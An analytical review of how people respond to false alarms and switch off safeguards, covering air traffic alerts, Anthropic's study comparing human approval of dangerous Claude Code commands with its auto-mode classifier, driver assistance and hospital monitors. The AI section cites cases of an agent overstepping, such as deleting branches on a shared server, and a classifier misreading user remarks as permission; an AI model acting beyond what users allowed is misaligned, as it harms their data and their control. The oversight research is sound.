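Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when two aircraft appear likely to come closer together than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five American facilities. They found that 47% of the alerts were false, and recorded whether and how soon an aircraft changed course after each alert. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond to them more slowly, and their aircraft did not come too close more often. The paper concludes that cry-wolf "appeared to be absent."

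One likely reason is that controllers can look at the radar and judge for themselves. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students did the same work in the chemical plant but could now inspect a container before deciding, which took about eight seconds. The tendency to ignore alarms almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, the students inspected most of the flagged containers and made the right decision 98% of the time. But the inspections reduced how much other work they did. In the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, students completed about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

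In a third experiment, with 60 students, each inspection took nearly twice as long, but people still inspected most alarms unless nearly all of them were true. A fourth group of 60 also had a second task. This time, three of the 12 students for whom only 10% of alarms were true ignored more than 90% of them. A busy person may therefore stop checking alarms they would check on a quieter day, even though the device is just as reliable.

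In the radar study, controllers also often acted before the alert. This is good practice, but it makes the records hard to interpret, because a change of course counts as a response whether or not the alert prompted it. A controller who watched the radar closely and ignored the alerts could look very responsive. The records show that false alerts did not visibly harm the control of traffic, but controllers may still have trusted the alerts less.

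The alerts were also fairly reliable by laboratory standards. About 53% were true, well above the 39% at which participants in the experiment by Getty, Swets and colleagues still mostly responded quickly. Other systems are much less reliable. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a West African system produced over 11 months, and expert reviewers classified 313 as false. Two true alerts are far too few to show whether controllers had become slower to respond.

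Stakes and training may also matter. A student in the chemical plant experiment lost two points for a wrong decision, while a controller's mistake could kill hundreds of people. A comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect of false alerts, since the facilities may also differ in traffic and staffing.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most of the alerts it examined received no response, but many of them were very brief. Counting unanswered alerts without considering their length would have given a much worse impression of controllers. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route facilities, which handle aircraft between airports, were nuisance alerts. They based this estimate partly on how often and when controllers responded,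 so using it to explain why controllers ignored alerts would be circular.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

A permission prompt displays the command so that the user can check it, but the approval rate cannot show whether people do. Anthropic therefore measured how people respond when a command is dangerous, in a study published in August 2026. The company makes Claude Code, the product tested, and published the results to support its decision to make auto mode the default.

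Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also tested its auto mode classifier on the same commands. Readers can calculate how often the testers and the classifier agreed from the published totals.

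| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped very little, since requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with the 937 stopped by the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

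The safeguard was on when each of these commands appeared, yet about 86% of the dangerous commands got through. A deployer who looked only at the switch-off rate would have seen full protection. This is the most direct evidence that a safeguard can be on and still provide almost no protection.

Fatigue probably explains much of the fall from 17% to 5%. But people who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Planting several dangerous commands in each session would show whether individual testers get worse as the session goes on.

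Testing each person several times would also show whether a few people read every prompt or everyone reads a few. A result of 13.6% from one command per tester is consistent with both. If some people are reliably careful, a company could send them its riskiest approvals. If everyone reads about one prompt in seven, the company would have to change the prompts or show fewer of them.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Developers whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the commands easier to catch than most real mistakes. The rate for ordinary users could be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to match the classifier's.

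### What the classifier's score leaves out

Anthropic did not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this study. Without that figure, 89% is hard to judge, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, gives a false alarm rate of 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real actions from the company's employees.

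The classifier in that account has a fast first stage that errs on the side of blocking and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first flags. On its own, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Adding the second stage cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

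These real cases are harder than a planted command because they arise from the user's own request. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of the code, and the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

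If one action in a thousand were dangerous and the classifier caught 83% of them, it would block nearly five harmless actions for each dangerous one, even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%. A person who had to handle every block might well start to ignore them. In auto mode, however, the agent usually handles a block itself by trying another approach, so a false block causes the user little trouble.

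Anthropic compares the classifier with people as they typically behave. It calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past auto mode.

### Whether a better prompt helps

People may approve dangerous actions partly because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. For example, an agent may have permission to open a customer file and to send email, although the user has forbidden it to share the file. If the prompt shows only the email, the action will look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested an approval screen for such cases. Some reviewers saw a full log of the agent's actions, and others saw the same evidence organised around the consequences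 of the next action. The second group gave fewer unsafe approvals, understood the situation better and decided faster. The sample was too small to be sure that the difference in approvals was real, but the result suggests that the wording of prompts contributes to mistakes usually blamed on inattentive users.

Results also depend on what counts as approval. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others, on websites designed to manipulate visitors. They watched the agent's work as a video. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. Someone who looks away therefore approves everything, whereas an agent that waits for a click at least stops when nobody is there.

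### From one session to a lasting setting

Participants in the experiments by Dixon and by Manzey could ignore an alarm but could not turn it off. Ignoring alarms is easier to reverse than switching them off, because someone who ignores them during a busy hour can start responding again when the work eases without first changing a setting.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closer to testing a lasting decision. Participants supervised an AI assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day, such as sorting email and getting to the airport. One group allowed or denied each action. A second let the assistant take any action it judged to fit the request and ask when it was unsure. A third first wrote standing rules for the assistant to follow. These rules resemble a saved setting, but the study took only about 15 minutes, so no participant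 still had a rule in place after their work or their opinion of the assistant had changed.

Such changes seem to matter in practice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that their permission decisions depended on the task and the environment as well as the risk. They also watched an agent more or less closely depending on how much they trusted it, how much time they had and how tired they were.

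Because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, the chemical plant experiments can show that a lower positive predictive value causes people to ignore more alarms when they cannot check them. But researchers can't use these results to predict what share of drivers or developers will switch a safeguard off, or for how long, and it is unclear whether such estimates would be too high or too low. Participants have little to lose, which may make them more careless than real users, but they also go home after an hour or so, before the alarms have annoyed them for long enough that they try to turn them off.

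## Driver assistance: vehicle inspections, trip logs and surveys

Unlike the people in those experiments, drivers can leave a safeguard switched off for years. Researchers have measured how many do so by checking the settings of parked cars, recording trips and surveying drivers. Even for a single feature, automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash seems imminent, the published figures range from 5% to 34%. The trip records also show which drivers override a system and on which roads, and this can matter more for safety than the overall rate.

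### What inspectors found at dealerships

IIHS has inspected cars at American dealerships in three rounds, recording which systems were on. This method doesn't rely on owners to remember what they did or to report it honestly. IIHS excluded systems that turn back on every time the car starts.

IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) gives results from the first two rounds. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025) describes the third. "Front crash prevention" in the table means a warning of a collision ahead, automatic braking, or both.

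| Round | Cars | Lane systems on | Front crash prevention on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hondas, summer 2015 | 265 | 33% | All but one car |
| Nine makes, published in 2017 | 983 | 51% | 93% |
| Six makes, 2023 | Nearly 2,400 | 87% | 96% |

The Hondas had both kinds of warning. Nearly every owner had the collision warning on, but two-thirds had the lane warning off, so they were not rejecting safety equipment in general. Ian Reagan, who led the second study, said that lane alerts can trigger fairly often in normal driving when there is no imminent danger. Under the keep-it-on rule, drivers should turn off a warning like that first.

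Lane systems that only warn the driver were the most common type in the second round, but only 1% of cars in the third round had one. The rest had systems that could also steer the car back into its lane. Many carmakers had also replaced warning sounds with a vibrating seat or steering wheel. In the second round, 54% of the vibrating warnings were on, compared with 46% of the audible ones. By the third, four of the six carmakers mainly used vibration or let drivers choose it. The other two kept to lights and sounds, and far fewer of their cars had the system on.

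The way to turn the lane system off also changed between rounds. In the second round, drivers of most cars could turn it off with a button. The exception was the Volvo XC90, which required several steps in a menu, and 86% of these cars had the system on. In the third round, just over half of the cars used a menu, and their lane systems were again more likely to be on than those in the other cars.

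Aimee Cox, who led the latest study, described the new designs as "a lot less annoying" and slightly harder to switch off. Both changes raise the share of systems left on, but for different reasons. A vibration that bothers drivers less gives more of them reason to keep the alarm. Moving the switch into a menu doesn't change the alarm, and a driver who thinks the system is useless but never gets round to finding the setting is counted together with one who likes it. The menu may well prevent crashes by keeping the system on, but whatever it added to the 87% is not evidence that lane systems have improved.

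These comparisons were all observational. Volvo buyers may care more about safety than most people, and the XC90's system steered the car, a feature associated with higher use in the other models too. In the latest round, the share of lane systems that were on ranged from 56% for one carmaker to 99% for another. This gap is wider than the whole rise since the second round, so inspecting a different mix of makes could change the average considerably.

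Inspectors also can't tell who chose a setting. It may have been the driver's partner, a previous owner or the factory. This matters most for speed warnings. Visual warnings were on in 71% of cars, but audible ones were on in only 14%. IIHS recommends that carmakers deliver cars with speed warnings on, which suggests that some deliver them off. The 86% of cars with the audible warning off may therefore include many whose owners never changed the setting, so that figure may overstate how often drivers switch the warning off.

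All the cars in the latest round came from dealerships around Washington, DC. Owners who still use a branded dealership tend to have newer cars and may maintain them better than average. The results are probably good for comparing features within this group, but less so for estimating what share of all American drivers have a system turned on.

### Whether drivers keep the more accurate systems

Five times as many cars had the visual speed warning on as the audible one. Poor recognition of speed limits can hardly explain this difference, because both warnings rely on the same cameras and maps to find the limit. The problem seems to be the sound itself and its timing. Drivers who kept the sound on were more likely to have set it to start only at some margin above the limit.

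Drivers may prefer the less useful kind of warning. IIHS notes that drivers can easily miss a purely visual warning, while Cox and colleagues describe audible warnings as effective at reducing speeding. If a carmaker replaced its chime with a small light, drivers would probably switch the warning off less often but drive faster.

Researchers have measured accuracy directly, though not in the same cars. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports tests of three cars on British roads by Thatcham Research, a vehicle-testing organisation. European regulators approve speed assistance according to the share of distance over which it has the right limit. Thatcham also checked whether each car had the right limit at every point where the limit changed. The worst car was right over 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes,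 while the figures for the best car were 98.39% and 90.3%.

The share of speed-limit changes a car gets wrong would equal the share of distance over which it is wrong if every mistake lasted for a stretch of average length. The worst car was wrong at 25.7% of changes but over only 8.7% of the distance, so its mistakes lasted about a third of that length. It either corrected itself quickly or made most of its mistakes on short stretches. The best car's mistakes lasted about a sixth of the average stretch. Drivers are likely to notice a mistake when it starts, because the displayed limit changes and a warning may sound, so the share of changes is probably a better measure of how annoying a system is than the share of distance.

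All three cars also displayed limits that are not legal in Britain, such as 5 mph and 100 mph. If the cruise control follows the displayed limit, a mistake like this can make the car brake or accelerate harshly.

Thatcham argues that these mistakes lead drivers to lose confidence and switch the system off. This is plausible, but Thatcham published no figures on how many owners of the three cars do so, and three cars would be too few to show a pattern anyway. A test would need the accuracy and switch-off rate of many models with the same type of alert and the same off switch, because the dealership inspections suggest that the alert and the switch both have a large effect on the switch-off rate.

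FIA's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), a European survey of 13,374 drivers, gives mixed evidence. National motoring clubs recruited the drivers for the FIA, the international federation of such clubs. The survey found no correlation between a car's age and its driver's satisfaction with lane-keeping, although newer systems are presumably more accurate. The researchers suggest that buyers of new cars expect more.

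Drivers were less satisfied with lane-keeping on country roads than on motorways. The share who were completely satisfied minus the share who were dissatisfied was −7.5% on motorways and −24% on country roads. The researchers take this as a sign that the systems work worse on country roads, where they expect the largest safety gains. However, they inferred performance from satisfaction, so the result can't show that one depends on the other.

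Some drivers care about things other than accuracy. Özkan, Rowe and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing drivers’ intentions to use Intelligent speed Assistance*, summarise their earlier research on what predicts drivers' intention to turn on speed assistance. Drivers were keener if they thought it would help them avoid fines, and less keen if they thought it would restrict them or take away control. Most of these drivers had no such system, so they hadn't experienced its mistakes. But their answers suggest a problem that better cameras won't solve, because for someone who wants to speed, a limiter that is always right about the limit is worse than one that is sometimes wrong.

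### Who overrides a speed limiter

The most detailed trip records come from British trials of a system that kept the car to the speed limit unless the driver overrode it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator right down. Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007, *Overall Field Trial Results*) lent equipped cars to volunteers in Leeds and mainly rural Leicestershire, and analysed the driving of 79 people. Each was to drive for one month without the system, four months with it, and a final month without it. The cars recorded data ten times a second over 570,660 km, and the system was active for 352,109 km of that.

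Speeding fell significantly on roads with limits of 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph, even though drivers could override the system at any time. In the last month, when drivers no longer had the system, overall speeding returned to about its starting level.

Drivers overrode the system most on 70 mph roads, which are generally dual carriageways and motorways between cities. Men overrode it more than women, and younger drivers more than older ones. Drivers who had said beforehand that they intended to speed also overrode it more than those who had not. Lai and colleagues describe "a general tendency for those who need it most to use it least". The cars took speed limits from a stored database instead of reading signs, so misread signs cannot explain these patterns.

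The differences between groups also depended on the road, which a single override rate for each driver would not show. People who meant to speed behaved much like everyone else in towns and differed only on 70 mph roads. Private motorists overrode the system more than employees in the fleet trials did in towns, but less on fast roads.

Two earlier, much smaller studies from Leeds reached a similar conclusion. Jamson (2006), in *Would those who need ISA, use it?*, tested a speed limiter that drivers could turn on and off with steering-wheel buttons. Ten people drove in a simulator, and eight others drove a modified car along a 70 km route in real traffic. On the road, people who sped more without the system also used it less (a correlation of −0.43). The simulator results showed almost no such relationship (−0.05).

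Jamson reports the first of these correlations as statistically significant, but with eight drivers and one measurement each, a correlation of that size would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The larger trial is better evidence, though Jamson's study adds a description of how people behaved while the system was off.

On the road, drivers had the system on for about 60% of the time and off for about 40%. They were speeding for about a quarter of the time it was off, or about 10% of all driving time. For the rest of the time it was off, they were driving below the limit, where the system would have done nothing. A deployer who counted all the time off as lost protection would have overstated the loss fourfold.

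Use was much lower on one stretch of road with a 30 mph limit, directly after a 60 mph stretch in the countryside. Drivers had the system on only about 30% of the time there, and turned it off to speed. They said they felt pressure from the traffic behind. In the simulator, the other vehicles kept to the limit, so nobody felt that pressure, which may be why the two studies disagree. Better detection would not reduce the pressure drivers feel from other traffic when they use the system.

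The claim that those who need protection most use it least calls for caution. A speed limiter restricts only people who want to go faster, so keen speeders will almost inevitably override it most. They don't have the same reason to switch off emergency braking, which leaves them free to drive as they like. "Need" in these trials also means a tendency to speed, and the trials did not measure crashes. A driver who exceeds the limit on an empty motorway may gain less from the system than one who does so near a school. Participants in the larger trial also felt that the system made overtaking and driving in fast traffic riskier, so some may have overridden it for safety.

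Evidence on other safeguards suggests that the pattern extends beyond speeding. Jamson cites Leonard Evans's research on American crashes, which found that drivers in more severe crashes were less likely to be wearing a seat belt. A seat belt doesn't limit speed, so wanting to drive fast is no reason to leave it off. *Vehicle safety systems and the future of driving*, a 2023 survey by the British road safety charity Brake, found that 47% of men and 35% of women had switched off at least one of their car's safety features.

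### How 80% of drivers can mean 65% of crashes

If risky drivers are more likely than others to switch the system off, coverage is lower than the share of drivers who keep it on. Suppose 1,000 drivers would have 100 crashes without the system. Of these drivers, 200 risky ones would have 60 of the crashes, and the other 800 would have 40. Half of the risky drivers switch the system off, compared with 12.5% of the rest. Suppose too that within each group, drivers who switch it off are no more likely to crash than those who don't.

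| Group | Drivers | Keep it on | Crashes without the system | Crashes with the system on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky drivers | 200 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 700 | 40 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 100 | 65 |

The carmaker could truthfully report that 80% of drivers keep the system on, but it is on in only 65 of the 100 situations where it could help. If it prevents a crash in half of the situations where it is on, it will prevent about 32 crashes, rather than the 40 the carmaker might expect.

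The same 80% could go with very different coverage. Coverage would be 90% if the 200 people who switch off were all in the low-risk group, but 40% if they were the 200 risky drivers. Dealership inspections can't narrow this range because they record how many cars had a system off, not how likely each driver was to crash.

In this example, the gain in coverage also depends on which drivers a deployer persuades to turn the system back on. Persuading 50 of the risky drivers would raise coverage from 65% to 80%, while persuading 50 of the others would raise it to only 67.5%, although the switch-off rate would fall by five points in both cases. Coverage can also fall while the switch-off rate improves. If a redesign led 80 careful drivers to turn the system back on and 20 risky ones to turn it off, the share of drivers with the system on would rise to 86%, but coverage would fall to 63%.

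Nobody has published the figures needed to do this calculation for a real lane system, but crash data allow a rough check. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017) describes a study that used police reports to compare cars with and without lane departure warning. After the researchers allowed for differences between the drivers, cars with the warning had 11% fewer crashes of the types it should prevent, and 21% fewer crashes of those types that caused injuries. The researchers knew which cars had the warning but not whether it was on.

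At about the same time, inspectors found lane systems switched on in a third to a half of cars. If coverage was also about a half, the warning must have prevented roughly 41% of the injury crashes that would have happened with it on. If coverage was a third, it must have prevented about 64%. A Swedish study of Volvos had found a reduction between these two figures, at 53%. Jessica Cicchino, who carried out the American study, similarly estimated that its results would have matched earlier ones if drivers had always kept the warning on.

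This calculation assumes that drivers who switch the warning off are as likely to drift into a crash as those who leave it on. If they are more likely to, coverage was lower than the inspections suggest, and the warning works better when it is on than the calculation shows. Either way, about half or more of drivers had switched off a device that reduced injury crashes by a fifth across all the cars that had it. An engineer who looked only at the switch-off rate might have removed the device.

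### Why surveys of one feature disagree

Survey estimates of how many drivers switch off automatic emergency braking vary more than sixfold, even though it rarely acts and drivers have little reason to turn it off. In the German survey of truck drivers that ETSC reports, 5% said they switch it off. Brake's *Choosing a new vehicle*, a later survey by the charity, gives 5.7% for British drivers. Suncorp Group's *New AAMI Crash Index research shows one in five drivers disabled their*, from the Australian owner of the insurer AAMI, gives 16%. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech Meant To Save* (2026) reports 21.3% from a British poll for a chain of car dealers. The British consumer organisation Which? found 34%.

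The percentages measure different things, as the table shows. Its last row gives the result of the American dealership inspections for comparison.

| Source | Who was counted | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSC | German truck drivers | Say they turn it off | 5% |
| Brake | British drivers, many without the feature | Have switched it off | 5.7% |
| Suncorp Group | Apparently only Australians who had switched something off | Turned it off or down | 16% |
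| Carscoops | British motorists | Disable it outright | 21.3% |
| Which? | British car owners | Switch it off at least some of the time | 34% |
| Cox and colleagues | American cars that keep their last setting | Off when inspected | 7% |

The Australian figure is the most misleading. About one driver in five said they had switched off a safety feature, and the 16% for emergency braking seems to be a share of that group. If so, only about 3% of all the drivers surveyed had switched off emergency braking. The British charity's figure needs adjusting upward. Only 31.1% of drivers, about 600 people, said their car had emergency braking, and 87 said they had switched it off, or roughly one in seven of those who could have. After these corrections, the Australian figure drops from almost three times the British one to below it.

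Two other Australian results show how much the figure depends on who is surveyed. The polling company Pureprofile ran the AAMI survey in June 2025 with a representative sample of over 2,000 drivers, according to Insurance Business (2025). In August it surveyed 2,024 people for another insurer, IAG, and all of them drove cars with assistance systems. Insurance Business' *NRMA Insurance data shows rear-end crashes are Australia's most common collision* reports that six in ten of them were disabling these features, three times the share in June. Australian drivers are unlikely to have changed their behaviour that much in two months. A sample that includes drivers without the features will give a lower figure, because those drivers have nothing to switch off.

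Press reports can add mistakes. Smy's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems study shows* describes the AAMI research as a survey of more than 480,000 people who had made insurance claims. AAMI reviewed that many claims, but the figures on switching off came from the 2,000 or so drivers.

The wording of the question probably explains much of the 34%. Someone who turned emergency braking off once, on a narrow lane where it kept reacting to hedges, could truthfully say they switch it off some of the time. An inspector would almost certainly find that person's system on. The survey and the inspections could therefore both be accurate for the same drivers. If 34% of drivers switched the system off, each on one trip in five, it would be off on 6.8% of trips, close to the 7% the inspectors found.

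IIHS reported that front crash prevention was on in 96% of the cars it inspected, counting a car if either the warning or the automatic braking was on. Automatic braking was off in 7% of cars, ranging from none of one manufacturer's cars to 14% of another's.

Systems that reset at each start widen the gap between surveys and inspections. Hyundai told Which? that its drivers can deactivate assistance systems each time they start the car. The survey counts someone who does this on every trip, but the American inspections excluded such cars because they covered only systems that keep their last setting. The 34% and the 7% therefore describe different countries, different units and partly different kinds of car.

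Surveys also rely on drivers knowing what their cars do, and only 30.6% of the drivers in Brake's 2025 survey said they knew all of their car's safety features. In the poll reported by Carscoops, more drivers said they disable emergency braking (21.3%) than said they avoid lane-keeping (nearly 18%), but lane-keeping was the less popular of the two in the other four surveys and at the dealerships. Some people in this poll may have confused the features, or the questions may have treated them differently.

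Comparing features within one survey avoids some of these problems, because the same people answer about each feature. Among German truck drivers, 5% said they switch off emergency braking and 56% said they switch off lane-keeping. Whatever makes these drivers more or less willing to admit to switching things off should affect both answers in roughly the same way.

### The reasons drivers give

Asking drivers why they switched a feature off can help to separate explanations that look identical in a switch-off rate. Brake asked about each feature separately. Of the people who had switched off lane-keeping, 60.1% found it annoying and 23.2% did not think it would make them safer. For emergency braking, the two reasons were almost equally common, at 35.7% and 33.4%, and another 18.2% did not understand what it does. In the keep-it-on rule, annoyance relates to the burden of each alarm, and doubt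 about safety relates to how much harm heeding an alarm would prevent. An explanation from the dealer might persuade drivers who do not understand a feature to turn it back on, but it would do little for those who find it annoying.

People who had disabled speed assistance gave Which? different reasons, and most said they did not need it. In AAMI's survey of Australians, 69% of those who had switched something off called the features annoying, distracting or too sensitive, and only 13% said they did not trust them.

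A system that drivers call "annoying" may still be accurate. One driver told Which? that her Hyundai corrected the steering when she crossed the centre line to get past parked cars around Greater Manchester, and that she found the sudden movement of the wheel terrifying. The system had detected the line correctly, which would count as a success in a test of lane-marking recognition, but it could not tell that she meant to cross it.

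In the FIA survey, 30.7% of respondents said they actively switch off lane-keeping, compared with 12.8% for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The most common reason for switching off lane-keeping was unpleasant interventions (54.4%), followed by lack of reliability (32.8%) and unpleasant warnings (27.9%). Drivers could apparently choose more than one reason, since these figures add up to more than 100%, but about two-thirds still did not mention reliability.

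Drivers may not accurately report why they switch a feature off. A driver who likes to speed may prefer to say the speed warning is distracting. Someone who feels a sharp tug on the wheel may call it unpleasant without considering whether the car was right. The reported reasons are probably more useful for comparing features than for working out exactly how many people would turn a system back on if it made fewer mistakes.

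Germany, Austria and Denmark supplied 92.3% of the survey answers, and the researchers describe the typical respondent as a frequent driver with a strong interest in technology. Such people may be more patient with the systems than most, or more critical. FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026), the press release for the study, adds that many drivers also used speed assistance less often, but the survey covered only cruise control and lane-keeping.

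Several organisations think better training would lead fewer drivers to switch these systems off. In the German truck survey, 32% of drivers had received no briefing on their vehicle's systems, and 45% had relied on informal instructions from colleagues. The FIA researchers found that drivers who felt very familiar with lane-keeping rated their satisfaction with it at 3.49 out of 5, while those who did not feel familiar with it rated theirs at 1.80. But the dislike may have come first, because a driver who hates the system and turns it off in the first week will never become familiar with it.

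Danish drivers were more satisfied than drivers in the other countries, trusted lane-keeping more and switched it off less. Among those who deactivated it, 30.9% in Denmark complained of unpleasant interventions, compared with 62.5% in Germany. Danish drivers had made more effort to learn about the systems, and their motoring club, FDM, promotes the safety benefits in its car tests. Denmark also has a young car fleet and, the researchers suggest, better roads. Almost 95% of the Danish respondents were men, and men were somewhat more satisfied than women across the whole survey. Because only Denmark showed this pattern, the researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from drivers' knowledge and how much from road markings.

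## Hospitals: silenced monitors and overridden drug alerts

Researchers can often tell whether hospital staff were right to silence an alarm or override an alert. With lane-keeping, they can count how many drivers switch it off but can rarely tell whether a particular driver was right to do so. Hospital monitors store the signals behind each alarm, and a patient's record shows much of what the doctor knew when overriding a drug alert. Using such records, researchers have found two types of alert that doctors override equally often, although the overrides are almost always right for one type and mostly wrong for the other.

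Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm is abnormal or a reading is outside set limits. Prescribing software checks each new order against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function, and a doctor who overrides its warning often picks a reason from a list. Override rates are much easier to measure for drug alerts because each alert goes to one person who has to answer it, while anyone on the ward may hear a monitor.

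### A month of alarms in intensive care

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. There were 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

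The team then checked all 12,671 alarms from six types of heart-rhythm alarm that the hospital had set to sound. Four nurse scientists compared each alarm with seven electrical traces of the heart and, where available, with blood pressure and oxygen readings. For example, they classed an alarm for a stopped heart as false if any of the seven traces showed a heartbeat. Pairs of reviewers rated 300 of the alarms independently and agreed on 95% of them. Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false.

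| Alarm | What it is meant to detect | Number | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | A run of beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, at a moderate rate | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | A fast run of such beats | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause | Three seconds without a beat | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | A slow run of such beats | 1,260 | 96.7% |
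| Asystole | No heartbeat | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping | 158 | 32.3% |

In the last row, two in three alarms were real, so a nurse who had learned from experience that nine in ten were false would badly misjudge them. One patient with unusually weak electrical signals produced 5,725 of the alarms, or 45%. This patient doesn't explain the overall result, because even if all of those alarms were false, about 80% of the alarms from everyone else were false too.

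Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Guidelines advise against drug treatment for ventricular tachycardia that lasts less than 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device had quickly ended 334 episodes. That left 168 true alarms for this rhythm, of which only 12 were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or more. Including false alarms, about one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 300 pointed to an episode long enough to treat.

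Such an alarm is worth having under the keep-it-on rule if the loss is more than 300 times the burden of an alarm, assuming that responding always prevents the loss. A death is much worse than 300 interruptions, but staff often could not prevent one by responding. The 12 alarms came from six patients. Three had do-not-resuscitate orders and died. Staff tried to resuscitate the other three, and one survived to leave hospital. The alarm may still be worth keeping for that one patient, even though nurses almost always find nothing to treat when it sounds.

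The screen may not show which alarms are false. Movements such as brushing one's teeth can make the signal look like a dangerous rhythm. In one case, six of the seven traces seemed to show ventricular tachycardia and the seventh showed a normal heartbeat, but the bedside monitor displayed only two traces, neither of them the normal one. A nurse could have printed all seven or gone to look at the patient, but both take time, as did the inspections in the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues.

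Later counts are also high, but they are hard to compare. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* recorded 600,452 monitor alarms in one intensive care unit in 31 days, about one every 88 seconds for each occupied bed. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* found a median of 119 alarms per patient per day in eight units in Berlin between 2019 and 2021. With silent alarms included, the San Francisco count is about 1,250 a day for each occupied bed, so the choice of what to log can matter more than any difference between hospitals. Alarm rates also vary with the patients. In Berlin, those with a pressure sensor inside an artery had nearly five times the odds of a high alarm rate.

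In the unit with 600,452 alarms, staff acted on 5%. The study describes the other 95% as "non-actionable", but a log of staff responses can't establish whether an alarm needed one. Some alarms leave little time to act. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborn babies, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less.

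### Who switches the alarms off

Silencing an alarm is often the proper response. On the San Francisco monitors, the most urgent alarms keep sounding until someone silences them, so a nurse who runs to a patient in cardiac arrest presses the same button as one who silences the alarm from the central desk without looking. Regulators have warned of deaths after staff silenced alarms, but the number of button presses is a poor measure of how often silencing an alarm puts a patient at risk.

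Hospitals often make the more lasting decisions by choosing the default settings for a whole unit. The San Francisco hospital had added a sound to the alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm and pauses, which appear only as silent text on the factory settings. Together, these two types made up just over half of the 12,671 alarms that the nurses checked. Guidelines advise no treatment for accelerated ventricular rhythm even when the alarm is true.

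Two other changes to the factory settings caused trouble for a patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. The hospital had made the alarm for this condition audible and had lowered the upper limit for heart rate from 150 beats a minute to 130. The patient's heart rate was 130 to 135. Over six days the monitor produced 15,296 alarms for atrial fibrillation, which staff could see from the first day, and another 15,433 for a high heart rate. The nurse could have silenced the first alarm and raised the limit for the second, but did neither. Leaving everything on was a mistake, though a deployer who saw only the switch-off rate would have approved of it.

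Other hospitals have turned alarms off by default. The intensive care unit in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* turned off the sound for premature heartbeats in 2014. In 2016 it lowered the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay before the alarm from 10 seconds to 15. A transplant and cardiac unit described in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* switched off more alarms, including those for pauses and atrial fibrillation. These defaults apply to every new patient, but a count of how often nurses switch alarms off would not include them. They would probably lower that count, since nurses would have fewer annoying alarms to silence.

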